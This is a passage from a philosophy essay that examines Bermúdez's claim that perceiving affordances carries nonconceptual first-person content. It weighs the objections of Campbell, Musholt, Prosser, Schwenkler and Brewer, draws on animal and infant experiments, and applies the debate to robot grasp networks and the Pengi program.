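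The second step comes from Perry, whose shopper stopped only when he came to think "I am making a mess". The third step depends on how one explains an action. Besides a desire, an explanation usually needs beliefs about how things are and about what would satisfy the desire. A thirsty person crosses the room because she believes that there is a glass on the table and that going over there will get her a drink. Bermúdez calls the nonconceptual counterparts of these beliefs "protobeliefs", and he thinks that perceiving an affordance can supply both at once. An animal that sees a hollow as shelter goes in because of what it sees, without first having to work out that it could hide there.

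Bermúdez gives the example of an animal that meets the same predator twice, first alive and then dead. It perceives danger and flees the first time, then perceives food and eats the second time. To explain the change in behaviour, one has to cite what the predator offered the animal on each occasion, because the object it perceived was the same. Bermúdez uses this against the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that an animal without language may flee from something but is never aware of it *as* something to flee from. If Taylor were right, Bermúdez objects, we could not explain why the animal fled instead of approaching.

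The argument uses both features of causally indexical content. Its first step relies on the fact that an affordance depends on the perceiver's powers, and its third on the fact that perceiving an affordance bears on action. The argument is the strongest statement of this view, but it is not Bermúdez's whole position. He argues in *Ecological Perception and the Notion of a Nonconceptual Point of View* (1995) that ecological perception needs something added before it gives even primitive self-awareness.

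### Which creatures the argument covers

Bermúdez restricts the argument to creatures that pass his test for content: no fixed law connects stimulus to response, so their behaviour needs an intentional explanation, one that cites what a creature wants and how it takes things to be. The digger wasp *Sphex* fails the test. As people usually tell the story, the wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is below, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and she will repeat this many times over. (Real wasps are less uniform than the story.)

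It can be hard to tell by watching which creatures qualify. Rats that have learned that a tone signals food go to the food tray when they hear it, as if they expected this to get them the food. To test this, experimenters withheld the food whenever a rat went to the tray during the tone, but the rats kept going. Bermúdez concludes that a learned association between tone and approach drove them, and that they didn't represent approaching as a way to get fed.

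He sets four conditions for saying that a state represents something. It must explain behaviour that no law ties to the stimulus. It must interact with the creature's other states, including its wants and memories. It must have parts that can recur in other states, so that an animal that sees food in the open and a predator nearby can weigh one against the other. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong.

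The visual cliff is meant to illustrate error about an affordance. A sheet of glass covered a drop on the deep half of the apparatus and an opaque surface directly beneath the glass on the shallow half. Rat pups, snow-leopard cubs and human infants all preferred the shallow half. Children who could crawl or walk moved about normally there but froze on the deep half. Eleanor Gibson and her co-workers inferred that infants have an innate ability to see depth, which causes distress when combined with a fear of heights. James Gibson thought the infants directly perceived a place to fall off. On his account, which Bermúdez adopts, they perceived an affordance that wasn't there. We need to know how they took the floor to be in order to explain their distress.

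The experiment gives Bermúdez less support than he needs, because it shows that infants can be wrong but doesn't rule out that their behaviour follows a fixed law. Light from a floor far below the glass is much like light from a floor at the bottom of a real drop, so an infant with the rule "stop where the ground suddenly looks further away" would stop in both cases. An insect with that rule would make the same mistake. To exclude this explanation, one would have to keep the scene the same, change what the infant wants or remembers, and see whether her behaviour changes. It is also unclear what the mistake is. Greif (2019) complains that Gibson never clearly separates misperceiving an affordance from suffering a perceptual illusion. An infant on the glass may be right about how far down the floor is and wrong only about whether she would fall.

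Brinck (2000), in *On José Luis Bermúdez’ The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, objects that Gibson's theory can't supply content. For Gibson, a creature errs by picking up the wrong affordance, not by misrepresenting the world internally. This seems right about Gibson, but it does little to undermine Bermúdez's position. Bermúdez can use Gibson's theory to explain what information is available to a perceiver and his own four conditions to determine when a perceiver represents anything. Brinck accepts that much of Bermúdez's book would still hold if another account of perception replaced Gibson's.

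### Applying the restriction to robots

Bermúdez's examples here are animals and infants, but none of the four conditions requires a living body. The table compares two robots. One only carries out the grasp its network scores highest, while the other also has a goal and weighs several predicted affordances against that goal.

| Condition | Fixed grasp predictor | Robot that weighs affordances against a goal |
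|---|---|---|
| No law ties the stimulus to the behaviour | Not met: the same picture gives the same scores and the same grasp | Met: the same picture leads to different actions under different goals |
| The state interacts with other states | Not met: the scores go straight to the gripper | Met: the predictions combine with the goal |
| Its parts can recur in other states | Not met: the output is one number per grasp | Depends on the design |
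| It can be wrong | Met | Met |

Baxter's final network was wrong about a fifth of the time on new objects, but error alone can't be enough to give the robot a view of its situation, for the same reason as in the visual cliff case. Unpredictability isn't enough either. During part of its training, Baxter chose its grasps partly at random, so the same picture could lead to different grasps. That broke the law connecting picture and grasp, but a random number generator doesn't give the robot a view of its situation. Whether it has one depends on whether its other states affect what it does.

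One could give a grasp predictor a version of the rats' test. Suppose lifting a certain mug locks a cupboard, and the robot's task is to fetch something from that cupboard. The predictor scores only whether the gripper will hold the mug. Since the gripper does hold it, the score stays high, and the robot keeps lifting the mug even though this locks the cupboard.

Now take a robot that faces a mug standing in front of a drawer. Its affordance model gives lifting the mug a 0.90 chance of success and pushing it aside a 0.98 chance. A planner multiplies each number by how well the action would serve the current goal:

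| Goal | Lift the mug | Push the mug aside | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring someone the mug | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.98 × 0 = 0 | Lift |
| Clear the way to the drawer | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | Push |

The scene and the predictions are the same in both rows, yet the robot acts differently. If someone has glued the mug to the table, the robot will try to lift it and fail. The obvious explanation is that it wanted to deliver the mug and took it to be liftable, which has the form of an intentional explanation. The robot doesn't have to deliberate. Bermúdez supposes that when a creature has several protobeliefs and can act on only one, factors such as the strength of its wants determine which, and the planner's multiplication does something similar. In the scheme of Şahin and colleagues, a robot looks up a desired effect and finds what would produce it. This partly meets the remaining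 condition, because the same can or movement may appear in many different records.

One of two remaining doubts is whether a robot's goal is a want or just part of the stimulus. Some models take in a picture and an instruction together, and a fixed law may connect that pair to the movement that follows. Whether the law counts against the robot depends on how one describes the instruction, as part of the stimulus or as a want. A goal looks more like a want if it persists as the scene changes and affects how the robot uses many different predictions. By that measure, a robot that spends ten minutes clearing a kitchen is a better candidate for having a want than one that reacts to a single command.

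The other doubt comes from Bermúdez's rule that we should appeal to representation only where no simpler mechanical explanation will do. Engineers have the robot's program, so they can always give a mechanical explanation, though not always a simple one. If having a mechanical explanation ruled out representation in robots, a complete neuroscience would rule it out in infants too. Bermúdez suggests that mechanical explanations suit only behaviour that can be described without mentioning the surroundings. A robot that reaches for the same mug from a dozen positions makes a dozen different movements, which have the mug in common. But Baxter also passes this test, so the test is too generous by itself, and it seems better to rely on the four conditions together.

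A robot that weighs affordances against a lasting goal therefore meets the restriction about as well as the 15-week-old infants do, judging by the evidence from reaching. If the argument works for the infants, the robot's predictions also have nonconceptual first-person content. Many people will resist this conclusion because they doubt that the robot experiences anything. Bermúdez speaks of perceptual *experience* throughout, but none of the argument's four steps depends on experience. A defender of the view who wants to exclude robots has to add experience as a requirement and explain what it contributes.

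### Does bearing on action amount to reference?

The step most open to challenge is the inference from a state's immediate bearing on action to its having first-person content. First-person content depends on what a state is about, and a state can bear immediately on what a system does without being about that system. For example, when a smoke detector is wired to a sprinkler, its signal directly triggers the sprinkler, but the signal is about smoke and does not refer to the system. *Self-concernment without self-reference* defends the traditional view that self-consciousness requires a concept of oneself. Musholt (2015), in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, lists "non-accidental self-reference" and "immediate action relevance" as separate marks of self-conscious thought in Bermúdez's own account, and objects that perception can concern the self without representing it.

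A defender of this view can appeal to Perry's supermarket example. Perry's earlier belief about the messy shopper was already about him, but only the new belief, "I am making a mess", made him stop. If its effect on action shows that this belief is first-person, a perception's effect on action might show the same about the perception. A critic can reply that "I am making a mess" contains an element, "I", that recurs in "I am hungry" and "I was born in spring", while perceiving a cup as reachable may involve no such element.

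I think the best reply is to combine bearing on action with correctness. Suppose two robots are side by side, 0.90 m from a cup, one with a reach of 0.85 m and the other with a reach of 1.10 m. Each classes the cup as reachable and tries to touch it, but only the one with the longer reach succeeds. To explain why one was right and the other wrong, we have to say whose reach each verdict concerned, and it is the reach of the robot that the verdict guides. The verdict's role in action determines whose powers matter, and its correctness depends on those powers. So the verdict is partly about the robot, even if no part of the verdict represents it. The smoke detector is different because whether there is smoke doesn't depend on what the sprinkler can do, and the warehouse robot's maintenance log is different because its verdicts don't guide any action.

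This reply gives the defender more than a bare appeal to action, but the critic can still resist it. The bathroom scale's reading also depends on gravity without representing it. The defender can say that nobody uses the reading to control gravity, whereas the robot uses its verdict to control its own arm. The critic can reply that the verdict controls that arm simply because of how the robot is wired, so the verdict doesn't need to represent the robot.

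Bermúdez's recent work helps with one half of this dispute and complicates the other. In a special issue of Theoria (2026), Matheus Valente describes Ann and Bill, who are walking in the woods when a bear attacks Ann. They share all the relevant beliefs, including that whoever is under attack should curl up and the other should run for help. Ann curls up and Bill runs. Valente takes such cases to show that each of them needs a private "I"-thought that the other can't share. In *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation* (2026), Bermúdez replies that they act differently because they perceive different things. Each perceives how the world is arranged relative to them at that moment, and this connects their general beliefs to action. If he is right, perception explains much of what philosophers have used "I" to explain, even in adults who have the word, which supports the third step of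 the 1998 argument.

In the same replies, however, he says that the point from which one perceives the world cannot be part of the content of perception. He still holds that perception presents the self as subject, though not as an object. This is hard to reconcile with his 1998 claim that the self has a place in the content of visual experience, unless the self can have a place there without any element that stands for it. In that case, engineers could search a robot's network, find nothing that stands for the robot, and still not have refuted the view.

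## The view that affordances concern the perceiver without representing it

Bermúdez infers what a perception is about from what it does. John Campbell, Kristina Musholt and Simon Prosser accept much of his description of perception but resist his conclusion. Each holds that a creature can perceive what it can reach or lift, and act accordingly, without anything in its state representing the creature itself. On this view, an engineer who searched the network of the 0.85 m arm should expect to find nothing that stands for the arm.

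The three agree less about content. Musholt denies that perception represents the self at all. Prosser thinks the content of such states is about the perceiver, but that the perceiver can have them without separately representing itself.

### Rats in cloudy water

Campbell starts with navigation experiments in which rats are put in a pool of opaque liquid with a platform hidden just below the surface. The rats learn to swim to the platform from any starting point, as long as they can see the landmarks around the pool. On one model, a rat on the platform records its distance from each landmark. When it is next in the water, it compares its current distances with the recorded ones. It tends to swim towards any landmark that is now further away than recorded and away from any that is now closer, and its course combines these tendencies.

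Suppose the platform is 1.0 m from a lamp and 1.5 m from a poster, and the rat starts 1.6 m from the lamp and 1.2 m from the poster. It will head towards the lamp and away from the poster until its distances match the platform's. Every number in this calculation is a distance from the rat, but none gives the rat's position, and no term stands for the rat. Campbell writes that such an animal "may exploit the fact of these relations to itself" without having thoughts about them.

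The same goes for an animal that finds its way home by keeping track of its own movements. Campbell points out that it may do this without thinking about itself, just by updating the direction and distance of the nest after each stretch of travel. He extends the point to a richer model by the neuroscientist John O'Keefe, in which the animal stores a map centred on a fixed point in its surroundings. To reach a target, it works out the route from itself to the fixed point and adds the stored route from there to the target. Although this animal has to locate itself on a map, Campbell thinks the map still gets its significance from how the animal uses it to get around.

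Affordances involve more than location, because they concern what a creature can do with things. According to Campbell, a rat's appreciation that it must touch the platform to use it consists in the rat's behaviour. The rat tries to get to things it wants to interact with and to get away from things it doesn't. He contrasts this practical grasp of cause and effect with a reflective grasp, an understanding of how things affect one another whether or not one is involved. Only the reflective kind requires the thinker to consider itself as one thing among others.

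Campbell holds that self-consciousness requires a reflective grasp of oneself. A person has to understand that her present states result partly from her past dealings with the world and will help determine what she does next. For example, she takes a memory to be a trace of something she once saw, and knows she could have seen it only from a suitable place with nothing in the way. This understanding is part of what entitles her to use "I" to refer to herself. A robot that only predicts which cups it can reach has no such understanding.

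This is a high standard, and Bermúdez could agree that rats don't meet it but maintain that they have something more primitive. Campbell's argument against that weaker claim is that navigation doesn't require thoughts about oneself, which leaves open whether rats have them anyway.

### The self as an unarticulated constituent

Musholt's version borrows an idea from Perry, who imagined a place called Z-land whose inhabitants never leave or think about anywhere else. They say "it is raining" without adding "here". Their statement is true only if it is raining in Z-land, although no word in it, and perhaps nothing in the thought behind it, stands for Z-land. Perry called Z-land an unarticulated constituent of the statement.

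In *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, Musholt argues that the perceiver is an unarticulated constituent of perception in the same way. Seeing a cup as within reach gives a person information about what she can do, but she doesn't perceive this information as about her. She always perceives the world from where she is, so representing herself as well would be a needless burden. Musholt distinguishes having a perspective from being aware of having one. Şahin and colleagues left the agent out of a robot's records for a similar reason.

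Musholt claims that her account also explains why some judgments about oneself are immune to error through misidentification, which Bermúdez counts among the marks of self-conscious thought. A man who sees a cup in front of him and judges "I can reach that" may misjudge the distance, but he can't have correctly perceived that somebody can reach the cup and then mistaken that person for himself. Other judgments about oneself do allow this kind of mistake. If the man sees someone in a duffel jacket in a room full of mirrors, takes the figure for himself and judges "I am wearing a duffel jacket", he may be right that somebody is wearing one but wrong about who it is.

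According to Musholt, the second judgment is immune to misidentification because it doesn't rest on identifying anyone. The man perceives the cup as reachable and then applies his concept of himself, which makes explicit what was implicit in the perception. She objects that if perception did represent him, it is hard to see why it couldn't sometimes represent the wrong person.

The objection is weaker than it looks. The rule for using the word "I" guarantees that it represents only the speaker, and a nonconceptual representation of the self might have a similar guarantee. Musholt herself, in a discussion with the philosopher John Schwenkler, was not certain that rival accounts couldn't explain the immunity to error through misidentification. In *Perception, nonconceptual content, and immunity to error through misidentification*, Cahen and Musholt later wrote that this immunity is important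 for what it shows about privileged ways of coming to know about ourselves.

Robots show how much the immunity depends on wiring. Suppose a technician crosses the cables of two neighbouring arms, so that the camera and network of the first now control the motors of the second. The network classes a cup as reachable, which is true of the first arm, but the second arm reaches for it and misses. The error concerns which arm can reach the cup. Philosophers have imagined a human equivalent, in which someone feels the position of another person's limbs as if from the inside. Musholt replies that in our world such experience always concerns the person who has it, and that this is enough for her purposes. The link is easier to break in robots. Still, the crossed cables fit her diagnosis, because the mistake lies entirely in the wiring. The network never identified an arm, so it could not have misidentified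 one.

### One distance instead of two positions

Prosser gives the most precise account of how a creature's perception can concern the creature without representing it. He imagines a creature, C, that lives on a line and eats objects called Os. It catches an O by shooting out its tongue when the O is exactly one metre away. To predict the strike, an onlooker would normally need to know the positions of both C and the O. If C is at the 14-metre mark and the O is at the 15-metre mark, the onlooker subtracts 14 from 15 and finds that the O is one metre away.

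Without subtracting anything, C could send out a sound and strike if the echo returns within about six thousandths of a second, in air. The delay depends on the positions of both C and the O, but C responds to it without registering either position. A more skilful C that could extend its tongue to different lengths would also need only the delay. Seeing its own reflection would make no difference to C's hunting.

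Prosser calls C's representation of the distance *first-person redundant*. A representation of a relation between oneself and something else is first-person redundant if one can judge that the relation holds without separately representing oneself. He explains this by counting the pieces of information a judgment requires. To judge that Smith is tall, I need only Smith's height, but to judge that Smith is taller than Jones, I need Jones's height too. Likewise, to judge that Smith is near, I need to know only how far away Smith is, but to judge that Smith is near Jones, I need to know where both of them are. Prosser doesn't define a "piece" of information, but the examples make the contrast clear enough.

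He applies the same idea to Campbell's causal indexicals. A traveller who lifts a suitcase can feel that it is heavy without comparing its weight with her strength, but to judge whether it is heavy for her son, she has to compare its weight with his strength.

In *Self-Locating Content in Visual Experience and the ‘Here-Replacement’ Account*, the philosopher Jonathan Mitchell describes a man moving house who finds a piece of furniture too heavy and drops it. His brother then lifts it with ease, and the man realises that heaviness is relative to the lifter. Mitchell denies that this shows the furniture had felt "heavy for me" all along. A feeling that it was simply heavy would explain just as well why the man dropped it, so there is no need to add "for me" to the content of the feeling.

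When a cup is 0.90 m from the arm in the earlier example, the arm's network receives only the number 0.90 and rejects the cup. By contrast, a computer that watches a workshop from the ceiling decides which of two arms should fetch the cup. The cup's position, measured along the bench, is 2.90 m.

| | Position of base | Distance to cup | Reach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 2.00 m | 0.90 m | 0.85 m | Out of reach |
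| Arm 2 | 3.60 m | 0.70 m | 1.10 m | Within reach |

For each verdict, the computer needs the positions of the cup and the arm, as well as the arm's reach. The arm's own network needs only one number, which makes its verdict first-person redundant.

The network represents neither the arm's position nor its reach, but for different reasons. It doesn't need to represent the position because the camera measures distance from the arm, so the input changes whenever the arm or the cup moves. The reach is fixed in the trained network, which can't adjust to a longer arm. The traveller does adjust, since the suitcase immediately feels heavier when her arms are tired. Leaving the body out causes the network no problems only as long as the body stays the same.

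Some robot models represent the arm's body explicitly. A network that receives an embodiment descriptor, like that of Walter and colleagues, calculates what its own arm can reach in the same way as it would for any other arm, so its results are not redundant in Prosser's sense. But nothing in the calculation identifies the arm as its own.

Even if a self-representation is redundant for a judgment, the creature making the judgment may still have one. C could have a detailed representation of itself that plays no part in its hunting. To infer that C has no self-representation because it needs none, one must add something like Musholt's point about needless burdens, which is a reasonable guess about animals. For robots, engineers can instead check what the network receives and test what it computes.

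### The regress

Prosser's boldest claim is that redundant representations are indispensable. He begins with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know every fact about their world that one can state without words like "I" and "here". They know where each god is and what surrounds each of them, but neither knows which god he is. They seem unable to act on what they know, except by moving at random and hoping it works. Learning another fact of the same kind couldn't help, because they already know them all.

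To explain what the gods lack, Prosser introduces some notation. Let R be a relation that determines how a person can act on a thing, such as being within reach of it or having it on one's left. Then

R(S, o)

is a representation that person S stands in relation R to object o, in which the representation of S does some work. Anyone can have it. The braces in

R({S}, o)

mark a first-person redundant representation of the same fact. Only S can have it. If I see a lamp to the left of a man in a mirror and the man is me, my representation has the first form. If I see the lamp to the left in the ordinary way, it has the second.

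Now suppose that I am S and want to pick up o.

1. In the ordinary case I represent R₁({S}, o), which I might put as "it is to the left", and I reach out.
2. Suppose I have only R₁(S, o), "it is to S's left". I am then in the same position as anyone else who wants S to pick up o. They would have to do something to S, such as giving S a push, and so would I. For that, I must represent some relation R₂ in which I stand to S.
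3. Since I am S, this representation is either R₂({S}, S) or R₂(S, S). If it is R₂(S, S), I am once more in the position of anyone who wants to make S act on S, and I need a further relation, R₃.
4. R₃ raises the same choice. The series

   R₁(S, o), R₂(S, S), R₃(S, S), …

   can lead to action only if it reaches a representation with braces.

Prosser concludes that ordinary human action always depends on a first-person redundant representation, though he allows that an imaginary god could act without one, by bringing things about just by specifying them. He also denies that the representation has to be an indexical. Words like "I" and "here" signal that a speaker has such a representation, but we could have managed without them.

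The regress can arise in the workshop. The ceiling computer sends both arms the message "arm 2 can reach the cup", which has the form R₁(arm 2, cup). Because both arms receive it, neither should move yet. Sending a second message, "arm 2's commands move arm 2", doesn't help, since both arms receive that as well. The engineers solve the problem by storing the number 2 in one controller and programming it to start its motors whenever a message contains that number. The stored number is a label for arm 2, and one could call it a representation of the arm. But it makes arm 2 move only because a match starts whichever motors are wired to that controller, with no further check on whose motors they are. When an arm works alone, its network classifies the cup as reachable and sends the result straight to the motors, without using a label.

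A critic in the spirit of Cappelen and Dever may object that a cable stops the regress here, and that a cable doesn't represent anything. Prosser's work suggests a reply. He discusses someone with telekinetic powers who tries to move object A towards object B and finds B moving instead. She was wrong about how she was related to the two objects, and Prosser takes the possibility of error to imply representation. The arm's assessment of the cup can be wrong in this sense, but a cable can't, even if it breaks. So the assessment represents the arm's relation to the cup, and the cable allows it to do so without a label for the arm. Prosser says the regress argument would work equally well for states that control movement below the level of awareness, so the representation needn't be conscious.

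This puts him closer to Bermúdez than Musholt is. R({S}, o) has the same content as R(S, o), so the arm's verdict, if it has content at all, is about the arm. The arm can reach this verdict without any explicit awareness of itself. A follower of Bermúdez could accept this and reply that the 1998 argument was meant to establish only content about oneself. The two would then disagree only about whether such content should count as a form of self-awareness.

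### The block I'm pushing

Artificial intelligence researchers had used a similar idea decades earlier. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays a video game without an explicit model of the game's world. The player moves a penguin through a maze of ice blocks and makes it kick the blocks at the bees that chase it.

A conventional program of the time would have kept a list of facts about every object. The course notes *Situated Activity* give the example of entries recording that block-213 is a block, is at coordinates 427 and 991, and is next to bee-23. To decide what to kick, such a program needs general rules about any block *x* and any bee *y*, and must then find a pair that fits them. With 50 blocks and 4 bees, there are 200 possible pairs.

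Pengi represents things under names such as "the-block-I'm-pushing" and "the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-block-next-to-me". Each name refers to whatever currently plays that role. When the penguin starts pushing a different block, that block becomes the-block-I'm-pushing, and the program does not need to register the change. Rules can then apply directly to the roles, without variables. Such representations are called *indexical-functional* because they pick things out by their relation to the agent and their part in its activity.

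The names contain the word "I", but no symbol in the program stands for the agent. Each hyphenated phrase is a single label written for human readers. If the programmers replaced "the-block-I'm-pushing" with "slot 4" throughout, the penguin would play as before. The agent is an unarticulated constituent of each label, like Z-land in talk about the weather.

The game complicates the comparison with C because it shows the maze from above, with the penguin in it. A program that works from this picture has to find the penguin before it can tell which block is next to the penguin. In that respect the program is more like C hunting by means of its reflection than C listening for an echo. A robot with a camera on its own body avoids this complication.

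Pengi was part of a wider argument about how much thinking activity requires. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman recalls that several researchers concluded independently in 1985 that activity doesn't require plans. But success at one game doesn't show how far an agent can get without a symbol for itself. In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock argue that sophisticated thinking in a general-purpose agent requires a mental "I". Both claims could be true, since kicking a block at a bee demands much less than managing one's affairs over several years.

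### Inside the rotating drum

The examples so far concern where things are or what one can do with them. In *Vision, Self-Location, and the Phenomenology of the 'Point of View'*, Schwenkler argues that accounts of vision that leave out the self fail for movement. He criticizes what he calls the Minimal View, which he finds in Perry and Campbell. On this view, vision presents things as "to the right" or "below", never as "to *my* right" or "below *me*".

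His main example is a person sitting inside a large drum with vertical stripes on its inner wall. When the drum starts to turn, she at first sees it turning, but soon the drum seems to stand still and she seems to be spinning the other way, although she hasn't moved. Many people find this illusion so convincing that they feel sick. The table compares three stages of her experience, assuming the drum turns at 30° per second.

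| Stage | How the drum seems to move | How she seems to move | How the stripes cross her view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drum turns | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| The drum turns, and she sees this correctly | 30° per second to the left | Not at all | 30° per second to the left |
| The illusion | Not at all | 30° per second to the right | 30° per second to the left |

The Minimal View can describe the last column, but that column is the same for the second and third stages, which look quite different. It can add that the drum seems to move in one stage and not in the other. But the illusion also contains a new appearance of movement, which belongs to neither the stripes nor the drum. Schwenkler concludes that the perceiver herself seems to move, and that vision can therefore represent her location even when no part of her body is in view.

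He rejects several other explanations. The difference isn't one of belief, because the illusion persists in people who know exactly how the drum works. He also doubts that it consists only in dizziness or other bodily feelings. The illusion seems to strengthen when people concentrate on how things look and weaken when they concentrate on their other senses, though he admits this is an empirical question. It isn't enough to say that "someone" seems to move, since that would also describe watching another person walk by. Some find it absurd to say that we see what is out of view. He replies that we see a cat behind a picket fence as a whole cat, including the hidden parts.

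This argument is a bigger problem for some of the three versions of the view than for others. Prosser suspects that it can be answered, but adds that even if it can't, it doesn't threaten first-person redundancy. Musholt suggests that experiencing one's own motion may just be experiencing motion from the inside, without representing who is moving.

Mitchell offers a more detailed alternative. He agrees that the Minimal View needs repair, and gives the example of a golf ball flying towards a golfer. "The ball is approaching" doesn't adequately describe what she sees, because a ball can also approach the green. Her experience must also represent the place the ball is approaching, but Mitchell thinks it can do this with a nonconceptual equivalent of "here" instead of "me". "The ball is coming towards here" gives her just as good a reason to duck. In the drum, the perceiver first sees everything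 spinning relative to here and then, during the illusion, here spinning relative to everything. But places don't spin. Mitchell replies that an illusion may present a place as doing something that no place can do. This reply is strained, and his account works better for the golf ball than for the drum.

None of this transfers directly to robots. Schwenkler's argument depends on how the illusion looks to the person in the drum, and nobody has established that anything looks any way to a robot. Schwenkler (2009), in *Space and Self-Awareness*, separates his question about conscious experience from questions about how a visual system processes information. But the drum also illustrates a problem that arises for any system with a camera:

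movement across the image = movement of the object − movement of the camera

With leftward movement counted as negative, −30 could be −30 − 0 or 0 − 30, and the image alone doesn't determine which. C faces the same ambiguity, because its echoes return sooner and sooner whether it is approaching the O or the O is approaching it. This doesn't affect what C should do, since it strikes at one metre either way. But a delivery robot needs to distinguish the two cases, because it should give way to a trolley rolling towards it and can steer around a parked one.

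To tell these cases apart, the robot also needs its own speed, which it can get from sensors on its wheels. This value comes closer to representing the robot than anything in the arm's network does, because it can change while the surroundings stay the same, and it can be wrong when everything else the robot registers is right. Even so, the robot stores only "0.5 metres per second" and doesn't record whose speed it is, just as the traveller doesn't have to register for whom the suitcase is heavy. Schwenkler makes a related point about location, noting that a perceiver can measure positions from where it is without representing that point *as* where it is. Some tasks, such as the delivery robot's, therefore require more information about the robot itself than C's does, but they don't obviously require a term for the self.

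### A difference in use or in content?

Bill Brewer (1994) replies to Campbell's lecture in *Thoughts about Objects, Places and Times*, questioning the contrast between practical and reflective grasp on which the lecture depends. He gives the example of his mental map of Oxford, which includes his own position. He can use it reflectively, to work out which of several people walking different routes will arrive first, or practically, to get home by way of the supermarket. Brewer asks why we should think the map has a different content in each case. Practical and reflective creatures may differ only in what they do with their representations.

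Brewer supports this by describing people who might be capable of only one of these uses. Some patients with brain damage ignore everything on their left but still have fairly complete mental maps of familiar places. Such a patient might reason well about routes but get hopelessly lost when walking them. Other people might find their way easily but be unable to reason about routes in the abstract. Brewer presents these cases as possibilities rather than findings, so they show only that Campbell needs a further argument.

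He also suggests that awareness of oneself as an object might be practical. A squirrel that retrieves its nuts is sensitive to the fact that it was the common cause of many scattered stores. A one-man band has to adjust his drumming to his harmonica because he is producing both. We all duck, twist and squeeze through gaps in ways that fit our own size, shape and flexibility. If this counts as awareness of oneself, Campbell is wrong that self-consciousness requires reflection. But whether it counts is in dispute, since Campbell can describe the squirrel as he described the rat, as exploiting facts about itself without having any thoughts about them.

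With robots, one can ask what else a representation could be used for, beyond what the system happens to do with it. The network whose only input is the distance to a cup cannot be used to work out whether the longer arm next to it could reach the cup, because it has no input for an arm's length. Giving it a more reflective use would mean rebuilding it. Here the difference lies in the representation itself, as Campbell's position requires. The network that Walter and colleagues trained is more like Brewer's map. It can be used for its own arm and for any other arm of a suitable kind, and engineers could use the same outputs to guide a movement or to compare designs on paper.

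## The view that self-awareness needs something more than affordances

Bermúdez thinks self-awareness requires more than perceiving what one can do. In *Ecological Perception and the Notion of a Nonconceptual Point of View* (1995), published three years before his argument that affordances have first-person content, he holds that Gibson's account is "not itself sufficient for self-awareness, even of a primitive form". Campbell and the philosopher Christopher Peacocke also describe capacities that go beyond perceiving affordances, though the three disagree about which matter. An affordance model could lack any of these capacities, and researchers can test a robot for most of them.

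### A creature without a past

Bermúdez reworked the paper into a chapter of his 1998 book. The chapter's argument starts from P. F. Strawson's reading of Kant, according to which a subject of experience must be able to distinguish the order of its experiences from the order of the world. Someone who walks round a house sees the front before the back, but the back was there all along. Strawson thought drawing this distinction required concepts, including the concept of oneself as having experiences.

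Bermúdez wants a version that infants and animals could satisfy. A creature has what he calls a *nonconceptual point of view* if it takes a route through space and time and its perception reflects an awareness that it is taking that route. To have one, it must be able to distinguish, over time, its experience from what it experiences.

According to Gibson, a walker can see from the streaming of the scene that she is moving and where she is heading. Bermúdez tests whether this kind of perception is enough for self-awareness by imagining a creature that lives entirely in the present, so that every experience is new to it. This creature can see what is within reach and feel where its body ends. But it can't take things to exist when it isn't seeing them, because that would mean taking them to exist in the past or future. So it can't distinguish a thing from its experience of the thing. It can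 still distinguish its own body from other things, because touch reveals that difference at a single moment.

Baxter's grasp network is a lot like this creature. It scores each patch of a photograph independently. If the same mug appears twice, nothing in the second set of scores identifies it as the same mug.

### Memory that refers back

The network does have a past in one sense, because tens of thousands of grasp attempts shaped it. Bermúdez distinguishes two ways the past can affect a creature. He describes a patient with severe amnesia who learned to use a computer over many sessions, although at the start of each one he said he had never used a computer. The earlier lessons affected what he did even though he had no thought of them. In what Bermúdez calls conscious memory, by contrast, a past experience has its effect through a present experience or thought that refers back to it.

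Gibson's theory provides only for the first kind. He thought that perception improves because perceptual systems become more sensitive with practice, and he rejected the idea that the mind adds stored memories to what the senses deliver. Training an affordance model is similar. Bermúdez adds the ability to recognise something as a thing one has met before. The simplest case is recognising a place. A creature can do this from a feature it finds there, such as warmth or water, even if it has no idea of a lasting physical object.

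It is hard to tell whether an animal that can't talk has this ability. Bermúdez relies on an experiment that David Gaffan published in 1977, in which monkeys watched 25 coloured slides, each shown twice in random order. Pressing a lever earned a sugar pellet during a slide's second appearance but not during its first. After training, two rhesus monkeys distinguished first from second appearances with 90% accuracy, with an average of nine other slides in between. They couldn't have done this by associating particular pictures with sugar, because each picture was rewarded only when they had seen it before.

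A grasp network whose training has ended would fail this test. It would respond the same way both times a slide appeared, so it would be right exactly once per slide and score 50%.

But the test is easy for other machines. A program that keeps a list of the pictures it has seen would score 100%, and few people would call it self-aware for that. Bermúdez can accept this, since he thinks recognising places is necessary for a point of view but far from sufficient. A cruder device is more of a problem for him. Suppose each picture leaves a fading trace, and the device presses the lever whenever a new picture matches a trace. The trace is an effect of the picture's first appearance, but it is unclear whether it *refers back* to that appearance. Bermúdez suggests that an unanalysable feeling of familiarity may be a basic building block of cognition. If that feeling is what separates the monkeys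 from the device, we can't detect it from their scores.

### From affordances to a map

Even a creature that recognises places might only move from one familiar feature to the next, without any idea that the places lie at distances and directions from one another. Bermúdez argues that to be aware of its route, the creature must grasp that places keep their spatial relations while things move among them. He concludes that Campbell's causally indexical thoughts, such as "within reach", can't provide this grasp, because every creature for which places matter to action has such thoughts, whether or not it has an overall representation of its surroundings.

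Bermúdez first excludes two kinds of behaviour that only look like a grasp of space. One is repeating a learned sequence of movements. The other is following a signal that happens to vary with location, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it steers along an infrared beam to its dock. He then requires three abilities and illustrates each with an animal experiment.

The first is thinking about different routes to the same place. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik taught rats a maze with a short, a medium and a long route to food. The medium route had been the rats' second choice, but when Tolman and Honzik blocked the short route beyond the point where the medium one rejoined it, the rats went straight to the long one.

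The second is keeping track of where things are as one moves. Experimenters led Alsatians on leads from a starting point to two pieces of meat, one 40 m away and the other 24 m away, with an angle of 30° between the two paths. They then let the dogs go. A dog that reached one piece and retraced its steps to get to the other would walk 64 m. The direct line between them is

√(40² + 24² − 2 × 40 × 24 × cos 30°) ≈ 22.6 m

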